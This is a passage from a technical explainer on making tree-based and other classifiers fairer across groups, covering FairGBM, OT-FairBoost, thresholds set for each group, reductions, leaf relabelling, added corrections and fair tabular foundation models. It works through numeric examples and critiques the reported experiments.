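| 0.95 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 80.2% | 66.6% |

The fairness of ordinary LightGBM ranged from 36% to 78% depending only on which trained model the rule selected. A comparison with a single unpenalised model can therefore make a fairness method look much better or worse than it is. The last row is probably the most useful for a bank that cares mainly about catching fraud. If fairness is the ratio of the two FPRs, the worse-off age group was wrongly blocked about 2.8 times as often as the other group with LightGBM and about 1.25 times as often with FairGBM, whose recall was 0.7 points lower.

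FairGBM enforces its fairness constraint only at a score threshold of 0.5, and Cruz and colleagues expect the constraint to fail at other thresholds. For the bank, they therefore added the 5% cap on the overall FPR as a second constraint during training, which shifts the scores until a threshold of 0.5 gives the required FPR. A developer who later changes the threshold would have to retrain the model, whereas a penalty on whole score distributions should still work after some change in the threshold.

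### Matching score distributions in OT-FairBoost

OT-FairBoost (July 2026) is the closest of these methods to MinDiff, because it penalises the distance between the groups' score distributions. Shilova and colleagues use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Like the Wasserstein penalty described earlier, it pairs the groups' scores by rank, but it averages the squared differences. For equalized odds, the method compares the groups' scores among people with the same label.

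If T(s) is the score in the other group that is paired with s, and n is the size of the person's own group, the score gradient is:

(2/n) × (s − T(s))

In the earlier example, where group 0 has scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and group 1 has scores of 0.2 and 0.4, the gradients are −0.1 and −0.2 for group 0 and 0.1 and 0.2 for group 1. The gradient for the highest score is as large in magnitude as any other, whereas MMD with a kernel width of 0.1 barely affected that score.

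The second derivative with respect to the score is 2/n, which is always positive, but LightGBM needs derivatives with respect to the raw output. The researchers multiply both derivatives by s(1 − s). This is correct for the gradient but not for the second derivative, whose exact value can be negative. Their value is always at least three times the exact one, so it is an upper bound that makes the steps smaller and avoids steps in the wrong direction.

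They also set all the second derivatives for pairs of people to zero. For pairs in different groups, this assumes that the other group's scores stay fixed during a round, as in the example where two people swapped places. Their experiments use a learning rate of 0.1, which limits the resulting error.

Tied scores are a further difficulty because the penalty has a kink at ties. Suppose two people in group 0 both score 0.5, and the two in group 1 score 0.3 and 0.9. If one of the tied scores rises slightly, it ranks higher and pairs with 0.9, so the slope is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. If it falls slightly instead, it pairs with 0.3, so the slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

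OT-FairBoost gives each of the two tied people a gradient of −0.4, the slope for a slight rise in that person's score alone. But if they stay in the same leaf, their scores must move together. The slope for moving both is −0.2 in total, while the two gradients add up to −0.8. Pairing each person with the average of the matched scores, 0.6, would give gradients of −0.1 each and the correct total.

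As the dataset grows, the two slopes converge only if each set of people with tied scores becomes a small share of its group. After the first tree, a leaf might contain 10% of a group, and those people pair with 10% of the other group's ranks no matter how large the dataset is. Later trees break up most ties, so the problem should matter mainly in the early rounds. In a simulation with 1,000 scores per group, including some ties, the researchers' formula closely matched slopes they measured by moving one score at a time, but this simulation didn't test moving a whole leaf at once.

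The experiment tested equalized odds between men and women on census data for 34,003 people in Tennessee. Label 1 means an income above $50,000. Performance is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The figures are averages over five folds, with the reported spread.

| Method | Area under precision–recall curve | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 77.3% ± 0.9 | 22.7 points ± 2.0 |
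| FairGBM | 76.2% ± 0.7 | 9.2 points ± 2.2 |
| OT-FairBoost | 77.4% ± 1.2 | 3.1 points ± 2.7 |

OT-FairBoost removed most of the gap without a measurable loss of performance, but the exact figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tried 100 random settings for each method and reported the one with the best weighted average of performance and fairness over the five folds. They describe no separate data for choosing the settings, so some of the result may be luck. OT-FairBoost's lead over FairGBM on this dataset is more convincing than the exact figure for its remaining gap, because FairGBM's settings were chosen the same way and the difference between the two methods is larger than either method's spread.

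The results on FairJob, a dataset of more than a million job advertisements shown to users, are weaker. The researchers targeted demographic parity and used default settings with λ = 10. The gap between the two groups' flagged shares hardly changed, from 1.35 percentage points to 1.30, but the ratio of the shares improved from 81% to 94%. These figures imply that, in the group flagged more often, ordinary LightGBM flagged about 7% of people and OT-FairBoost about 23%. The ratio therefore improved mostly because OT-FairBoost flagged far more people in both groups. It also took about 20 times as long to train, 243 seconds instead of 12.

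### What remains of the claim about tree ensembles

Fairness penalties can be used on boosted trees, as the experiments with adversaries, error-rate limits and Wasserstein distances show. They still can't be used on standard random forests, which have no loss to add the penalty to.

Boosting is less flexible than training a neural network because the gradients guide the choice of each new tree but can't adjust the splits of trees already in the model. MinDiff's Gaussian penalty also needs a replacement for its second derivative, and how well the penalty works in boosting is unknown. Boosted trees can memorise their training data, in which case any penalty computed on people with the same label would shrink, as it did in large networks.

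A developer who already has a random forest can use boosting to make it fairer. XGBoost accepts a separate starting output for each person, so boosting can begin from the forest's scores and add trees trained with the penalty. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* proposes something similar for any fixed model, with a second model that adjusts the predictions and a loss that keeps them close to the originals. Each person's starting score from the forest should come only from trees trained without that person's data. Otherwise the scores may fit the training labels so closely that the penalty has almost nothing to correct.

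## Ways to equalise error rates without gradients

A bank with a trained random forest can still equalise error rates across groups. It can change how it turns scores into decisions, retrain the forest on reweighted data, alter the trees, or add a small second model that corrects the scores. These options differ mainly in how much retraining they involve and whether they use each new person's group.

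| Method | Training required | Group needed for new people? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds by group | None | Yes |
| Reductions | Retrain the model many times | No |
| Fairness-aware splits | Retrain the model once | No |
| Leaf relabelling | None, but practical only for single trees | No |
| Added correction | Train a small second model | No |
| Fairness-trained foundation model | None for the user, but it replaces the forest | No |

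### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed the simplest method. The developer takes people with known labels and groups, computes each group's error rates at every threshold, and picks one threshold per group so that the pair meets the fairness criterion with the fewest mistakes. For a random forest, these people should come from outside the training data, because forests often memorise the data they were trained on.

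Suppose a classifier is less accurate for group 1 than for group 0, and each group has 100 people with each label.

| Threshold | FPR, group 0 | FNR, group 0 | FPR, group 1 | FNR, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 10% | 42% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 14% | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 24% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the classifier makes 74 mistakes and the FPR is twice as high in group 1 as in group 0. Thresholds of 0.4 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1 bring both FPRs to 16%, which satisfies equal opportunity with only two more mistakes. However, group 0 gets more false alarms, and the FNR gap widens from 6 points to 16. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 would equalise the FPRs at 10% without adding false alarms for group 0, but the classifier would make 79 mistakes.

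No pair of thresholds in the table achieves equalized odds. Whenever the FPRs match, the classifier has a lower FNR for group 0, so matching both rates requires making its decisions about group 0 worse. The least damaging way to do this keeps group 1 at a threshold of 0.5, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 25%. For group 0, the developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, which flags 24 people with label 0 and 90 with label 1, and then clears one in six of them at random. That leaves 20 and 75 people flagged, so both error rates match group 1's.

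The total is now 90 mistakes, and all 16 extra ones are about people in group 0. Nobody in group 1 benefits. Two people in group 0 with the same score can also get different decisions. Randomisation is unnecessary if some pair of thresholds gives both groups the same two error rates, but there may be no such pair, or the only such pairs may balance false alarms and misses poorly.

Hardt and colleagues estimated what equal opportunity and equalized odds would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial and ethnic groups. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, and 80.2% with equalized odds.

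They also proved that thresholds by group are close to the best possible method when the score is close to ideal, meaning the true probability of label 1 given a person's features and group. Among people with the same group and label, let d be the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share above it under the actual score and the share above it under the ideal one. The expected loss from using thresholds by group is then at most 2√2 × d above that of the best classifier that satisfies the criterion. With d = 0.02, this allows almost 6 extra mistakes per 100 people, so the theorem alone doesn't show that thresholds are good enough in practice.

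### Retraining on reweighted examples

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. The learning algorithm only has to accept a weight for each example, which random forests can do by counting some examples more heavily when measuring impurity.

For equal opportunity with two groups, each round minimises:

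error rate + μ × (FPR in group 1 − FPR in group 0)

The number μ is the current price of the gap. In a training set of 400 people, with 100 of each label in each group, a mistake about one person adds 1/400 to the error rate. Wrongly flagging someone in group 1 also adds μ/100, while wrongly flagging someone in group 0 subtracts μ/100. Multiplying everything by 400 gives the training weights:

| Person | μ = 0 | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.3 |
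|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, group 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Label 0, group 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Label 1, either group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A negative weight means the objective improves when the model wrongly flags that person, so the algorithm changes the training label to 1 and uses a weight of 0.2. Reductions can therefore level down too, by training the model to make mistakes about the better-off group.

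The full procedure is as follows:

1. The program starts with equal prices on all the fairness limits, so that they cancel out and every weight is 1.
2. It trains a model on the weighted examples.
3. It measures the model's error rates and raises the price of each limit that the model breaks.
4. It computes new weights and trains another model from scratch.
5. It stops when neither a different model nor different prices would change the objective by more than a small tolerance.

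The result is the whole collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. If one forest's FPR is 4 points higher in group 1 and another's is 4 points higher in group 0, choosing between them with equal probability equalises the expected FPRs. As with randomised thresholds, identical applicants can get different decisions. The finished system doesn't need anyone's group as an input, because group membership affects only the training weights.

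Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture has the lowest training error within the limits, up to the tolerance, provided that the learner finds the best model for each set of weights. Greedy trees don't guarantee this. Deep forests can also memorise the training data, which the program uses to measure error rates. If both FPRs are near zero on that data, the limits appear to hold and the weights barely change. Shallower trees would reduce this risk.

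Training many models also takes time. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that reductions took about ten times as long as ordinary training with boosted trees.

### Changing the splits or the leaves

A program can also account for fairness while growing a tree. One common approach scores a split higher for separating the labels and lower for separating the groups. The same impurity measure can be used for both, so the program can score each split on its own without gradients.

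In the earlier example of a lender with six borrowers, ordinary CART split at a debt of 35% of income, which gave FPRs of 0% and 50%. The table shows how far that split and the one between 50% and 60% reduce each kind of impurity. (The other three splits score worse under every rule here.)

| Split point between | Labels | Groups, everyone | Groups, label 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
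| 50% and 60% | 0.178 | 0.100 | 0 |

If the rule subtracts the group reduction for everyone, it still chooses the first split, by 0.167 to 0.078. If it subtracts the reduction only among people with label 0, it chooses the second, by 0.178 to 0.056, and both FPRs are 0%. As with MinDiff, the criterion the method promotes depends on which people it compares.

A random forest can use such a rule in every tree, as *Fair Forests* does. But the rule acts on one split at a time and doesn't limit the gap in error rates between groups in the finished forest. The forest can have such a gap even if none of its trees do. The developer also has to grow the forest again to apply the rule.

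Leaf relabelling changes the predictions of a finished tree instead. The older method mentioned earlier targets demographic parity, but the same idea works for false positives. Suppose a tree has an FPR of 5% for group 0 and 15% for group 1, with 100 people of label 0 in each group. One of its flagged leaves contains 9 people with label 1 and 7 with label 0, and 6 of those 7 belong to group 1. Relabelling the leaf so that it flags no one removes 7 false positives and adds 9 misses, a net increase of 2 mistakes. The FPRs fall to 4% and 9%, which halves the gap from 10 points to 5. Another flagged leaf contains 10 people with label 1 and 4 with label 0, and all 4 belong to group 1. Relabelling it would narrow the gap by only 4 points and add 6 mistakes, so the program should relabel the first leaf first.

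This kind of relabelling lowers false alarms without raising them for anyone, but more people with label 1 are missed. It suits a single tree better than a forest, because in a forest of 500 trees each person's score is an average over 500 leaves, and relabelling one leaf hardly affects anyone's decision.

### Adding a correction to a frozen model

MinDiff works with a random forest if the gradients pass through a second model instead, as in the post-processing of language-model classifiers described earlier. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, leave the original model unchanged and add a correction T to its raw output F:

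corrected score = σ(F(x) + T(x))

Here x stands for the person's features. T is a linear model or a small neural network, and only its parameters change during training. The loss is:

average KL divergence from the original predictions + λ × fairness penalty

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, and the penalty can be MinDiff's MMD. The forest's output is a fixed number in this calculation, so it doesn't matter that the forest has no useful gradient for its split points. For a forest, F is the log-odds of its score, and the developer has to move scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards to keep F finite. Because T depends on the features, it can also give different scores to two people in the same leaf, which tuning a tree's leaf values can't do.

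For logistic regression and related models, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this approach has the same solution, for every λ, as adding the penalty during the original training. The primary loss in these models equals its minimum plus a measure of the parameters' distance from their best setting, so staying close to the trained model is equivalent to keeping the primary loss low. The proof doesn't cover forests. In experiments with neural networks, a linear correction matched MinDiff applied during training.

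The correction was tested with random forests on Adult, COMPAS and two education datasets, HSLS and ENEM, using the equalized-odds version of the MinDiff penalty. The main comparison was with FairProjection, a post-processing method that transforms each group's scores differently. Compared with FairProjection, the correction reduced the average of the false-positive-rate and true-positive-rate gaps by up to 53% on Adult, 37% on COMPAS, 32% on HSLS and 50% on ENEM, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. These are the most favourable comparisons, and the two methods were closer elsewhere. Results with boosted trees followed the same pattern.

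The correction is also quick to train. On Adult, 80 runs covering eight penalty weights took 11.7 minutes, including training the original neural network, while applying MinDiff during training took 85.4 minutes.

The separate stage may also help when few people have disclosed their group. Ţifrea and colleagues kept group labels for only 0.1% of the Adult training data, which is a few dozen people. With MinDiff during training, the FPR gap vanished on those people but grew on the test data. Stopping early prevented this, but the resulting classifier was less accurate and did barely better than giving randomly chosen people the favourable outcome. The added correction reached similarly small gaps with much better accuracy. This result comes from one dataset, with a neural network as the original model, so the advantage may not carry over to forests.

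The correction doesn't take the group as an input, but its values can still depend on the group through other features. On the Adult dataset, they correlated strongly with gender and also varied with marital status and relationship among people of the same gender.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* uses the same design with an adversary in place of MMD. Both the original model and the correction are XGBoost models. Over 50 random seeds with five-fold cross-validation, the corrected model's accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of adversarial training on Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. However, the fairness measure is demographic parity, although the paper calls the target equalized odds. The Adult comparison also started from a poor model, which predicted a high income for almost no women and had an accuracy of 80.4%, several points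 below other boosted models on the same data.

### Replacing the forest with a foundation model

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. A developer gives it labelled examples along with new cases, and it predicts the labels of the new cases without further training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built fairness into that initial training, so developers who use their models don't need gradients.

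FairTFM is a network trained on 300,000 synthetic tables. In each table, a randomly chosen feature served as the sensitive attribute, and an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer was trained to predict it. The network thus learned to hide whichever attribute the user marks as sensitive. The user provides this attribute for the labelled examples but not for the new cases.

The table compares FairTFM with XGBoost on 12 tasks from six fairness datasets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person with label 1 above a random person with label 0. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two error-rate gaps.

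| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 78.0% | 0.803 | 9.9 points |
| XGBoost with reductions | 77.8% | 0.702 | 8.3 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 75.2% | 0.803 | 5.6 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 70.8% | 0.737 | 1.5 points |

FairTFM had smaller gaps but was less accurate. Its gaps may also be understated. In the results for these 12 tasks, every version of FairTFM has identical equalized-odds and true-positive-rate gaps, while the two differ for every other model. This could happen if the true-positive-rate gap was always larger than the false-positive-rate gap, but it could also be a reporting error.

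The results for reductions are odd as well. Kenfack and colleagues varied the permitted gap from 1 point to 90, which is practically no limit. The measured gap was 8.4 points at the strictest setting and 8.8 at the loosest, with an AUC of about 0.70 at both. The limit may have had so little effect on the test gap because XGBoost already satisfied it on the training data. The lower AUC probably comes from using a mixture of yes-or-no decisions, which gives only a few distinct scores and so ranks people less precisely, rather than from the fairness limit.

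In a separate test on income data from Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat reductions on equalized odds between men and women, but reductions did better between age groups. FairTFM's network is small, and the researchers expect larger ones to do better. For now, a developer who needs high accuracy would lose several points of accuracy by switching to FairTFM.

### Whether training needs to change at all

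Cruz and Hardt argue that researchers have underestimated thresholds by group because of two flaws in earlier comparisons. The first is that researchers usually require exact equality from thresholds but allow rival methods a small gap. In the threshold example above, exact equalized odds adds 16 mistakes, but allowing both error rates to differ by up to 5 points reduces this to 6. Cruz and Hardt therefore use a linear program to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap. The solution may still randomise some decisions.

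The second mistake is comparing methods that start from different models. A fairness method may look better only because its underlying scores are more accurate. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and choose a threshold for each group to maximise overall accuracy. This removes the fairness constraint, so they can compare the model's accuracy directly with that of an ordinary model.

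Their main experiment used five prediction tasks based on US Census data, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each and four racial groups. For each task, they:

1. trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each;
2. unprocessed all of them on validation data and selected the most accurate;
3. adjusted that one model's thresholds to every permitted equalized-odds gap;
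4. compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

On all five tasks, the single adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within the margin of error. This also held with only two racial groups and on a separate dataset of medical spending. The experiments involved 11,000 trained models in total.

This is strong evidence that thresholds are hard to beat on large tables of data, but the only fairness methods Cruz and Hardt tested were reductions, FairGBM and two ways of preprocessing the data, not MinDiff or adversarial training. The study also excluded images and text, where scores may be further from ideal. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate unprocessed model came from a fairness method, so ordinary training did not always provide the best starting point.

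Ţifrea and colleagues found that their correction often did better than methods that treat each group differently, which appears to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's results. But they compared it with thresholds only at exact equality, a practice Cruz and Hardt criticise. They also started from fixed random forests, whereas Cruz and Hardt could choose the best of 1,000 models. Thresholds keep the order of scores within each group, while an added correction can change it, so the correction can help more when the original scores are poor. A direct test would compare the correction with relaxed thresholds on the same forests.

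Cruz and Hardt's result is also of little use when developers don't know each new person's group, as with the Google product described earlier. Ţifrea and colleagues add that guessing the group raises ethical problems.

The law can also rule out separate thresholds for each group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids adjusting scores on those grounds, so an added correction could raise legal questions even though it doesn't take the group as an input.
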